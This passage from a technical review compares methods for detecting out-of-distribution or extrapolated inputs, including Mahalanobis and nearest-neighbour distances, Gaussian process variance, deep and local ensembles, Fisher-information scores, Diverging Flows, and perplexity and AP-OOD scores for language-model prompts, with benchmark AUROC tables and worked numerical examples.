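| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
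|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 66% | 0.852 | 51% |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 85% | 0.743 | 63% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 65% | 0.864 | 41% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.776 | 67% | 0.904 | 39% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 71% | 0.902 | 34% |
| Bounding boxes | 0.786 | 66% | 0.951 | 22% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.791 | 64% | 0.961 | 18% |
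| AdaScale | 0.844 | 52% | 0.973 | 13% |

The values for normalised relative distance, the Vendi Novelty Score and AdaScale are averages of Pasarkar and Dieng's results within each group of data sets. The other values come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, who proposed the bounding-box method. This method divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. For a new image, it counts the features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in each class, and weights the classes by their probabilities. AdaScale multiplies the features by a factor that depends on the image and then computes the energy score, rather than measuring a distance.

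The best methods separate far OOD images well, but near OOD images remain difficult. At a threshold that catches 95% of near OOD images, even the best distance-based score also flags 64% of in-distribution images. Class-wise Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance at detecting near OOD images.

The ranking is quite different for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
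|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 48% | 0.907 | 32% |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 50% | 0.897 | 32% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 39% | 0.922 | 25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.898 | 36% | 0.923 | 25% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 34% | 0.930 | 24% |
| Bounding boxes | 0.907 | 34% | 0.945 | 20% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.912 | 35% | 0.941 | 23% |
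| AdaScale | 0.839 | 77% | 0.880 | 61% |

AdaScale goes from best to worst, while nearest-neighbour distance is now close to the top. Results also depend on the network. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that class-wise Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet has a near OOD AUROC of 0.790 with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.554 with ResNet-50. In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, the Vendi Novelty Score had the best average AUROC over three ImageNet networks, at 0.885 against 0.868 for normalised relative Mahalanobis distance. On ViT-B/16, however, normalised relative Mahalanobis distance was slightly better.

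Using features from earlier layers can improve the detection of far OOD images but worsen that of near ones. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added features from four earlier layers to those of the last hidden layer in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of their bounding-box score rose from 0.835 to 0.899 on far OOD images but fell from 0.796 to 0.762 on near ones. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which differ between photographs and handwritten digits but are much the same in two collections of photographed objects.

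How the classifier is trained could matter too. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18 in four ways, including methods that pull images of the same class together in feature space. Ordinary classification training gave the most consistent AUROC on near and far OOD images. But they used a different OOD score for each training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

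Moving the features closer to the classes after training doesn't reliably help either. Wang and Xiao shifted each test image's features towards the class they most resembled. On ImageNet images not used to choose the settings, this raised the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.729. The same settings lowered the AUROC by 0.014 on CIFAR-10, 0.004 on CIFAR-100 and 0.006 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The shift makes unfamiliar images look more familiar too, and the AUROC improves only if the shift corrects the order of more pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images than it spoils.

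### Why classifier features can miss unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues argue that refining these scores cannot solve the underlying problem, because distance in a classifier's feature space does not measure whether an image comes from another distribution. Their classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate on those classes, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 at detecting dogs, whose features overlapped with those of cats.

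Scores based on the logits have the same weakness, since the classifier computes the logits from these features. They also fail to separate uncertainty about the class from unfamiliarity. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly gives no single label a high probability, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when Li and colleagues used them to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes. Classifiers also often gave confident predictions for pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar data sets, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax baseline accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

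To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates the features of ImageNet images from those of one unfamiliar data set, and tested it on other images from the same two sources. No real detector could use this method, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar data in advance. Even with these examples, the oracle could not fully separate the harder data sets from ImageNet, and Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a lower limit on the error of every feature-based method.

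This limit is only an estimate, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance would detect. Suppose all the unfamiliar images had the same features as the gap point. The eight training points are symmetric around (5,5), so any linear score would rank half of them above the gap point and half below, counting ties as half. Its AUROC would be 0.5, whereas distance to the nearest neighbour would have an AUROC of 1. The argument is much stronger when the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, as they do for cats and dogs, because then no function of the features can separate them.

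A second source of error is that a distance includes many features that don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points across four networks. For the two transformer networks, it closed almost all of the gap to the oracle.

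This improvement also depends on seeing the unfamiliar data first. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of new object classes, worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar images. On ImageNet-OOD, it improved detection with the ResNet networks but made little difference or worsened detection with the transformers. In the eight-point example, relative distance ignores the direction across the diagonal whether or not unfamiliar inputs differ along it, which suggests why no fixed rule can always work.

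### Better density models can be worse detectors

Class-wise Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model of the features with one Gaussian per class. A better fit does not necessarily make this model better at detecting unfamiliar images. Using ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix estimated from ImageNet with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary straight-line distance. The model fitted familiar images less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

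For example, suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A model with its mean at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, and its score increases with distance from 0 in either direction, giving an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far below 0 ruins the fit, but the score then increases with the input's value, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.

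The second score is better only because the unfamiliar inputs are known to lie above 0. If their mean were −2 instead, the second score's AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. The example shows that a density of familiar inputs alone cannot determine the best detector. As Li and colleagues point out, replacing density with typicality doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the property in which an input should be typical.

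One response is to train the classifier with examples of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it misclassified hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar photographs. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes by over 10% under changed conditions, such as blur.

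### Features from larger pretrained networks

If the problem is that classifiers learn too narrow a set of features, networks trained on broader data should do better. Li and colleagues agree that such training usually helps, but when they tested twelve networks of different sizes, they found that the improvement was slow. With the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Existing scores did worse than the oracle, and choosing features with knowledge of the unfamiliar data made up much of the difference.

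In May 2026, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil reported more encouraging results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without further training. They fitted a single mean and covariance to the features of the familiar images, ignoring the class labels, and used Mahalanobis distance as the score. They compared this with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to measure how typical an image's features are. The table gives the AUROC for a 200-class version of ImageNet, averaged over the near OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO, and for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

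| DINOv3 size | ImageNet-200, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200, ReSCOPED | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.864 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.923 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.970 |

Improving the features made much more difference than changing the score. With the largest network, the two methods performed almost equally well on ImageNet-200, although one describes the data by a single ellipsoid and the other uses a flexible model of local structure. Yahiaoui and colleagues report near-OOD results on ImageNet-200 for a ResNet-18 trained on its labels, with an AUROC of 0.619 for class-wise Mahalanobis distance and 0.848 for the best method in their table. The ResNet-18 differs greatly from the largest network in size and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether class labels are useful.

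A single mean can work, even though it gives the gap point the lowest possible score, if unfamiliar images rarely fall into the gap between clusters. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Barkley and colleagues found that the unfamiliar images moved farther from the overall mean as the network grew. Their results don't guarantee that unfamiliar images will rarely fall into such gaps in other data.

The new results give less reason for pessimism about near OOD images. A simple distance can separate many new classes from familiar ones without labels or examples of unfamiliar data, if the features are rich enough. But the results also support Li and colleagues' diagnosis, because the improvement came from networks that had learned more than the distinctions between a few classes.

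The objection about irrelevant features also stands, because Barkley and colleagues did not test an oracle and so didn't measure how much a distance still loses by including features that don't matter. Bigger networks also didn't help with every data set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell slightly, from 0.997 with the small network to 0.983 with the large one. An AUROC of 0.887 still means that the familiar image gets the higher score in about one in nine pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

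Large pretrained networks also make it less clear what counts as unfamiliar. Some of the networks in Li and colleagues' tests had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the ImageNet-OOD images. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply, while their accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed. DINOv3 may likewise have been trained on images similar to those in the benchmark's unfamiliar sets. The Mahalanobis score in Barkley and colleagues' tests measures distance from the user's reference images, such as ImageNet-200, rather than from all of the network's training data.

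## How far the training data leave the prediction undecided

Measuring distances between features takes the trained network as fixed. Another approach is to check whether other models that fit the training data equally well predict something different for the same input, as King and Zeng's line and quadratic do at X = 6.

A score of this kind needs a family of allowed models and a measure of how much their predictions vary. Leverage measures this variation for linear models, but it is harder to compute for more flexible models.

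### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. The function's values are almost equal at inputs much closer together than ℓ and almost independent at inputs many length scales apart.

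Before any training, the function's value has a variance of 1 at every input. The training responses rule out functions that do not match them, which leaves a variance of

V(x) = 1 − k′K⁻¹k

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k is the column of kernel values between x and each training input. If the responses contain noise of variance σ², K + σ²I replaces K. With a single training point x₁ and no noise, the formula becomes 1 − k(x, x₁)², which is 0 at the training point and approaches 1 as x moves far from it.

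In the eight-point example with a length scale of 1, the edge point (0,2) is one unit from (0,1). That neighbour alone would reduce the variance to 0.63, and the rest of the square reduces it further to 0.55. The gap point is more than five length scales from every training point, so its variance stays at 1.00. The table compares these variances with those of a linear model, which equal the leverage multiplied by σ².

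| Input | Variance, squared-exponential kernel | Leverage, linear model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gap point (5,5) | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Edge point (0,2) | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| (17,17) | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The two models rank the gap point and the edge point in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for that model's family of functions. The data determine a flat surface well at the gap point, but they hardly constrain a function that can change completely within a few units. The score therefore depends on which models are allowed. With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance cannot exceed 1, so it does not distinguish the gap point from (17,17) or from a point a thousand units away.

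The length scale matters as much as the type of kernel. With ℓ = 0.3, the variance is 1.00 at both the gap point and the edge point. With ℓ = 5 and no noise, it is 0.08 at the gap point and below 0.01 at the edge point. *Regression*, a chapter of Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, recommends choosing such settings by how probable they make the training responses. The responses then affect the variance through these settings, although they don't appear in its formula. But they don't show whether the function is equally smooth where there are no data.

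Computation is the main practical obstacle. Factorising K takes about n³/6 operations for n training points, and computing the variance at each new input takes about n²/2 more. The textbook's robot-arm dataset has 44,484 training examples, so factorising K would take about 15 trillion operations, and each new variance about a billion. Rasmussen and Williams instead used an approximation based on 4,096 of the examples.

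### Ensembles of independently trained networks

Neural networks have no such formula, but we can train several of them and compare their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train every network on the full training set, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the examples. They recommend five networks by default. For a numerical prediction, the standard deviation across the networks can serve as the extrapolation score. For a classifier, they measure disagreement as

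D(x) = KL(p₁‖p̄) + … + KL(p_M‖p̄)

where p₁ to p_M are the networks' class probabilities and p̄ is their average.

Disagreement is different from the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. If two networks each assign a probability of 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to dog, their average is uncertain, but D is 0 because they agree. If one network is certain of cat and the other of dog, the average is the same, but D is 1.39. The entropy of the average therefore doesn't separate unfamiliarity from ordinary uncertainty about labels.

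Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction for letters rose as they added networks. The networks' predictions differed more for letters that looked unlike digits and differed least for the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks in an ensemble. One benefit of adding networks is better accuracy. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten.

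### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. Network m predicts the true value plus b + eₘ, where b is an error common to all the networks and eₘ is the error specific to that network. The standard deviation across the networks depends only on the eₘ. If b is large and the eₘ are small, the networks agree closely on a wrong answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) identifies the same limit for checks that look for contradictions between models, since a consistent shared error produces no contradictions.

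Shared errors are common because the networks have the same training data and usually the same architecture. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, note that independently trained models tend to learn similar features, which leads to correlated predictions and shared failures. When they trained networks to have dissimilar features, the predictions became less correlated, but the networks' errors coincided only slightly less often.

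Even models from different developers can give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

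Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can even fall as their errors grow. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested ensembles of world models, which predict how a scene changes in response to actions. After ten steps of unfamiliar actions, the error in physical position was 2.6 times as large as with familiar actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. After 50 steps, disagreement was lower than with familiar actions.

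Results for atomic simulations are also mixed. Ensembles ranked force errors best in Lysogorskiy and colleagues' comparison, but *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between the spread of four models' predictions and the actual error.

### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues use a single trained network to estimate how much an ensemble's members would disagree. Their method, local ensembles, is based on small changes to the network's weights that leave its training loss almost unchanged. Each change gives another model that fits the training data about equally well. The score measures how much these changes would alter the prediction for a new input.

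The method has four steps:

1. Take the trained weights θ* and consider the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction.
2. Find the m eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute size, and make them the columns of a matrix U. The loss is nearly flat in the remaining directions.
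3. For a new input x, compute the gradient g(x), which contains the derivative of the prediction with respect to every weight.
4. Remove the part of the gradient that lies in the steep directions, and take the length of what remains:

E(x) = ‖(I − UU′) g(x)‖

This length measures how much the predictions of slightly altered networks disagree. Adding a small random change Δ to the weights, restricted to the flat directions and with variance ε in each, changes the prediction by approximately g(x)′Δ, which has variance ε E(x)². The score is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions across the altered networks.

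The eight-point example can show this with a model that has five weights:

θ₁ + θ₂x₁ + θ₃x₂ + θ₄q(x₁) + θ₅q(x₂), where q(t) = t(t − 1)(t − 9)(t − 10)

Every training coordinate is 0, 1, 9 or 10, so q is zero at all eight points, and changing θ₄ or θ₅ does not affect the training loss. The part of the gradient in these two flat directions is (q(x₁), q(x₂)). This is (400, 400) for the gap point and (0, 112) for the edge point, so their scores are 566 and 112, while every training point scores 0.

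Without the last two terms, the model is linear and the data determine all its weights, so it has no flat directions and the method has nothing to measure. The score also depends on how we write the model. Replacing q(x₂) with 10q(x₂) and dividing θ₅ by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged but raise the edge point's score to 1,120.

Local ensembles are closely related to the Laplace approximation, an older method that estimates the variance of a prediction as

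(ξ₁′g)²/λ₁ + … + (ξₚ′g)²/λₚ

where ξⱼ and λⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H, and p is the number of weights. For linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, this sum is exactly the leverage. It breaks down when some eigenvalues are close to zero, as they usually are in large networks. Local ensembles keep only the terms with small eigenvalues and don't divide by them.

### Finding the flat directions

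The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, so Madras and colleagues use the Lanczos iteration, which needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, and a program can compute that without forming the matrix. The iteration starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m rounds, it gives good estimates of the m steepest directions. The method finds these directions and removes them from the gradient because they are easier to estimate than the flat ones.

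If m is too small, some steep directions remain and the score overstates how undecided the prediction is. If m is too large, the method discards some flat directions and can miss real disagreement. Madras and colleagues do not give a rule for choosing m.

Memory is the main constraint, because the method stores m vectors of p numbers each. Their largest experiment used 3,000 vectors for a network with 1.37 million weights, which takes about 16 GB at four bytes per number. Scoring each image takes about four billion multiplications in addition to computing its gradient.

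### What local ensembles detected

Madras and colleagues first checked whether the score matched the disagreement within a real ensemble. They trained twenty networks on four tabular data sets and compared the average score for each test input with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The correlations were 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both house prices and the age of abalone, and 0.50 for the progression of diabetes. On the sine-curve data with a gap between 0 and 1, a score computed from only two steep directions detected inputs outside the training ranges with an AUROC above 0.9.

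A harder test of local ensembles added columns to the tabular data that were mixtures of two existing columns. The training data could not show which of these columns mattered, because several combinations of weights gave the same predictions. The unfamiliar inputs had ordinary values in every column but broke the relationship between the columns. Local ensembles detected these inputs better than nearest-neighbour distances did, whether the distances were measured between the inputs themselves or between the network's features.

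The results were less consistent on photographs of celebrities. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a label, "male" or "attractive", using only images where the label matched a second attribute, eyeglasses or a hat. For example, every man in one training set wore glasses and no woman did. The classifiers misclassified 1% to 6% of test images where the label and attribute matched, but at least 90% of those where they did not. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the mismatched images.

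| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minus the largest probability | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Best of three nearest-neighbour distances | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Local ensembles, gradient of the loss | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensembles, gradient of the prediction | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

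The version based on the loss computes a score for each possible label and takes the smallest, because the true label is unknown. It did best on the two tasks with the label "male" but did worse than chance on the other two. The version based on the prediction did best on one of those two, but far worse than chance on the first task. A user without examples of mismatched images would have no way to choose between the two versions.

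The score also helped select new training data. Starting with twenty labelled images of digits or clothes, Madras and colleagues repeatedly added the ten highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500. The resulting classifiers made fewer errors than those trained on randomly chosen additions.

They describe underdetermination as only one form of extrapolation. The data and the allowed models can fully determine a prediction that is still wrong. For example, the linear fit is wrong at the gap point when the true response is (x₁ − 5)². Local ensembles also include only networks close to the trained one, whereas independent training runs can reach very different solutions.

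Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduced the memory requirement by compressing each stored vector with a random projection that roughly preserves the lengths used to compute the score. They compared methods under a memory limit of three copies of the network's weights, which restricted the original method to very few directions but allowed the compressed version to use many more. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

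| Training data, unfamiliar data | Weights | Local ensembles | Compressed version | Independent networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 15,000 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 200,000 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CelebA, photographs of food | 4 million | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

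Compression helped in three of the five cases, but no method was reliable in all five. With a network of 200 million weights trained on ImageNet, the compressed version's AUROC for classes left out of training ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. The method removes so few directions in this case that the score may largely reflect the gradient's overall length, which can be shorter for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

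### A score based on Fisher information

Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, also ask how a small change to the weights would affect the output, but they test only one direction for each input. They choose the direction v that most quickly reduces the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, so a step along it usually makes the network more confident in its answer. The score, which they call the Fisher form, is

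F(x) = the sum over the classes y of p(y|x) × (D_v log p(y|x))²

where D_v is the rate of change as the weights move along v. A step of size ε changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ε²F(x)/2. Martin and Elster argue that this change should be large for inputs unlike those that determined the weights.

The calculation needs one gradient and one or two more evaluations of the network, and no stored directions. But unlike local ensembles, it does not check whether the step would worsen the fit to the training data. The training set affects the score only through the trained weights and the choice of threshold.

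Martin and Elster tried to detect landscape and street photographs whose green channel they had inverted. The Fisher form and the average entropy of five networks both had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the entropy of one network. On credit card transactions from a range excluded from training, both had an AUROC of about 0.70, and the entropy of one network again had 0.63.

The methods performed differently in a third test. Martin and Elster trained a classifier on cats and dogs but left out dogs that, roughly speaking, had dark backgrounds. The classifier labelled 99% of those dogs as cats. The five-network ensemble had an AUROC below 0.5, so it rated the missing kind of dog as more familiar than the dogs it had trained on. The Fisher form stayed well above 0.5 for much of the training but began to fall after about 15 passes through the data.

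Martin and Elster suspect that the score falls because the network becomes too confident. After 20 passes, its largest probability for the unfamiliar dogs averaged about 99%. With two classes, if f is the difference between the logits and p is the probability of one class, the score simplifies to

F = f² × (p(1 − p))³ × ‖∇f‖⁴

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the weights. If this gradient stays the same while p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the score falls by a factor of about 380. It is also zero when p is exactly 0.5, because the entropy is then at its maximum and has no slope. So the score can miss both a confidently wrong prediction and a completely undecided one. A user could stop training earlier, but finding the right moment would require examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

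### A model trained to give a warning

The training data leave a model's behaviour away from those data largely undecided, so another option is to choose a model that behaves in a recognisable way there. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) do this with Diverging Flows, a method they introduced in February that returns an extrapolation score with each prediction.

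The method uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a prediction in small steps. At each step, a network computes a velocity from the current position, the time and the input, such as a map of current temperatures. Training fits these velocities to straight paths from the noise to the correct answers. An ordinary flow-matching model tends to follow a smooth path to a plausible answer even when the input makes no sense.

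Diverging Flows also trains the network on altered inputs. It searches near each training input for the small change that most increases the model's error. Two penalties then apply until the velocity for the altered input differs from the straight-line velocity by a sufficient margin, one in distance and the other in angle. The score for a new input is the average distance between the path and a straight line joining its ends:

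S(x) = the sum over steps t of the average |zₜ − ((1 − t)z₀ + t z₁)|

Here zₜ is the position at time t, z₀ is the initial noise, and z₁ is the prediction. The average is over the coordinates. Computing the score adds about 0.8% to prediction time, but the search for altered inputs slows training.

Tsakonas and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the model predicted the next ten points on a spiral, and the unfamiliar inputs lay off the spiral. In the second, it predicted temperatures six hours ahead, and the unfamiliar inputs had artificial hot spots in cold regions. In the third, it turned handwritten digits into house numbers, and the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten Japanese characters or pictures of clothes. The table gives the AUROCs.

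| Task | Ordinary model, same score | Spread of three ordinary models | Diverging Flows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spiral | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.998 |
| Temperature | 0.599 | 0.863 | 0.991 |
| Digits, with clothes as unfamiliar | 0.527 | – | 0.987 |
| Digits, with Japanese characters as unfamiliar | 0.513 | – | 0.892 |

For the digits, the values in the last column come from altered inputs that the researchers designed by hand. The automatic search gave 0.955 and 0.860. This task has no ensemble result because one digit can correctly produce many different house numbers, so the spread would not indicate an error.

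On the temperature task, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar maps accepted 1.6% of maps with hot spots. The mean squared error on familiar maps was 0.00082, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.00081 but higher than the ensemble's 0.00067.

The low values in the first column show that the bending comes from the extra training and not from the score alone. The comparison does not show that bent paths are the best way to use this training, because no other method in the table was trained on altered inputs. An ordinary classifier trained to recognise those inputs might also do well, but Tsakonas and colleagues excluded methods that need a second network.

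Their proof that a path must bend by at least a certain amount also applies only if the path's velocities differ enough from a constant one, and training may not produce that difference for every unfamiliar input. The temperature model did have an AUROC of 1.000 on random noise and on pictures of digits and clothes, which were much further from the training data than the altered inputs. In the eight-point example, changing each coordinate by up to 1 would create altered inputs around the two squares but none near the gap point, so whether the path bends there would depend on how the network extends what it learned at the edges of the squares.

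## Scores for the prompts of language models

Most of the methods so far compare an input with a known set of training examples. This is difficult for a language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous amount of text that developers rarely publish. One exception is OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of its 32-billion-parameter version.

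It is also unclear which text should serve as the reference. A model first learns from general text (pretraining) and then from a much smaller set of examples that teach it to summarise, translate or answer questions (fine-tuning). OLMo 2's final training stage used only 1.6 billion tokens, 0.03% of the total. A prompt can resemble the pretraining text but be unlike any of the fine-tuning examples. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) list this ambiguity as an obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs to large language models, along with undisclosed data and the breadth of familiar text.

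Prompts also vary in length, but computing a distance requires the same number of features for every input. A prompt can be new even if all its parts are familiar. For example, a model's training data may include many sonnets and many tax codes but no sonnet about tax.

Most scores for text measure distance from a smaller reference set, such as the fine-tuning examples, rather than from the full pretraining text.

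### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no reference set, because it uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns to a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × the sum over the tokens of log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens at each step. The logarithm of perplexity is the density score −log p(x) divided by the number of tokens, so long texts don't score higher just for being long.

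Averaging also explains how a fluent text on an unfamiliar subject can get a low score. Suppose a text has 20 tokens: a strange name with a probability of 1/1,024 and 19 ordinary words with probabilities of 1/2. Its perplexity is only 2.7, lower than the first text's, because the predictable words outweigh the one token specific to the unfamiliar subject. In a longer text, even the name becomes predictable after a few repetitions, because each probability depends on the earlier tokens.

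Researchers compute perplexity for either the prompt or the model's output. The perplexity of the output measures how confident the model is in its answer, and this confidence can be misleading when the prompt is unfamiliar. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles, using articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the unfamiliar inputs. The perplexity of the summaries had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than chance. Jie Ren and colleagues observed in 2022 that a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, which may partly explain the result.

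### Averaging the features of a text

Ren and colleagues proposed measuring distance in feature space instead. A summarisation or translation model computes a list of features for every token of its input. They averaged these lists over the tokens, so every text has the same number of features whatever its length. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance between a new text's average and the mean of the training texts' averages. The same procedure works with the features of the output tokens.

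Averaging a text's tokens can hide what is unusual about the text. Suppose each familiar text has two tokens, one from each square of the eight-point example, such as (1,1) and (9,9). The average of those two tokens is (5,5). A text with tokens at (0,10) and (10,0) has the same average, although both its tokens are far from every familiar one. Any score computed from the averages will be the same for both texts.

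### AP-OOD

Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to avoid this problem by giving some tokens more weight than others. They start by writing the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w₁, w₂, … in feature space:

M² = the sum over j of (wⱼ′z̄ − wⱼ′m)²

Here z̄ is the average of the text's token features and m is the mean over the reference texts. AP-OOD uses attention pooling, which replaces z̄ with a weighted average that differs for each direction. The weight of a token with features z is proportional to exp(β wⱼ′z), so tokens that lie far along the direction count most. AP-OOD replaces m in the same way, by pooling all the tokens of the reference texts together. With β = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance if there are as many directions as features.

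In the example with two-token texts, with a single direction w = (1,1) and β = 1, the pooled value of wⱼ′z is 18 for the familiar text, because almost all the weight goes to (9,9). It is 10 for the unfamiliar text and about 19.5 for the eight reference tokens together. The squared differences from the reference are about 2 for the familiar text and 90 for the unfamiliar one, so the score now separates them.

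AP-OOD learns the directions from familiar texts alone, while the language model stays fixed. Training reduces the distances of these texts, and a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. For the main comparison, Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 texts from the model's fine-tuning data as the reference set, and gave AP-OOD about as many parameters as the Mahalanobis method's covariance matrix has.

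The table shows the results for PEGASUS. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar features close to a single point. The first four scores use the article's features, and perplexity uses the summary. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted as familiar.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
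| Mahalanobis, averaged features | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.884 | 40% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 | 0.804 | 61% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 5% |
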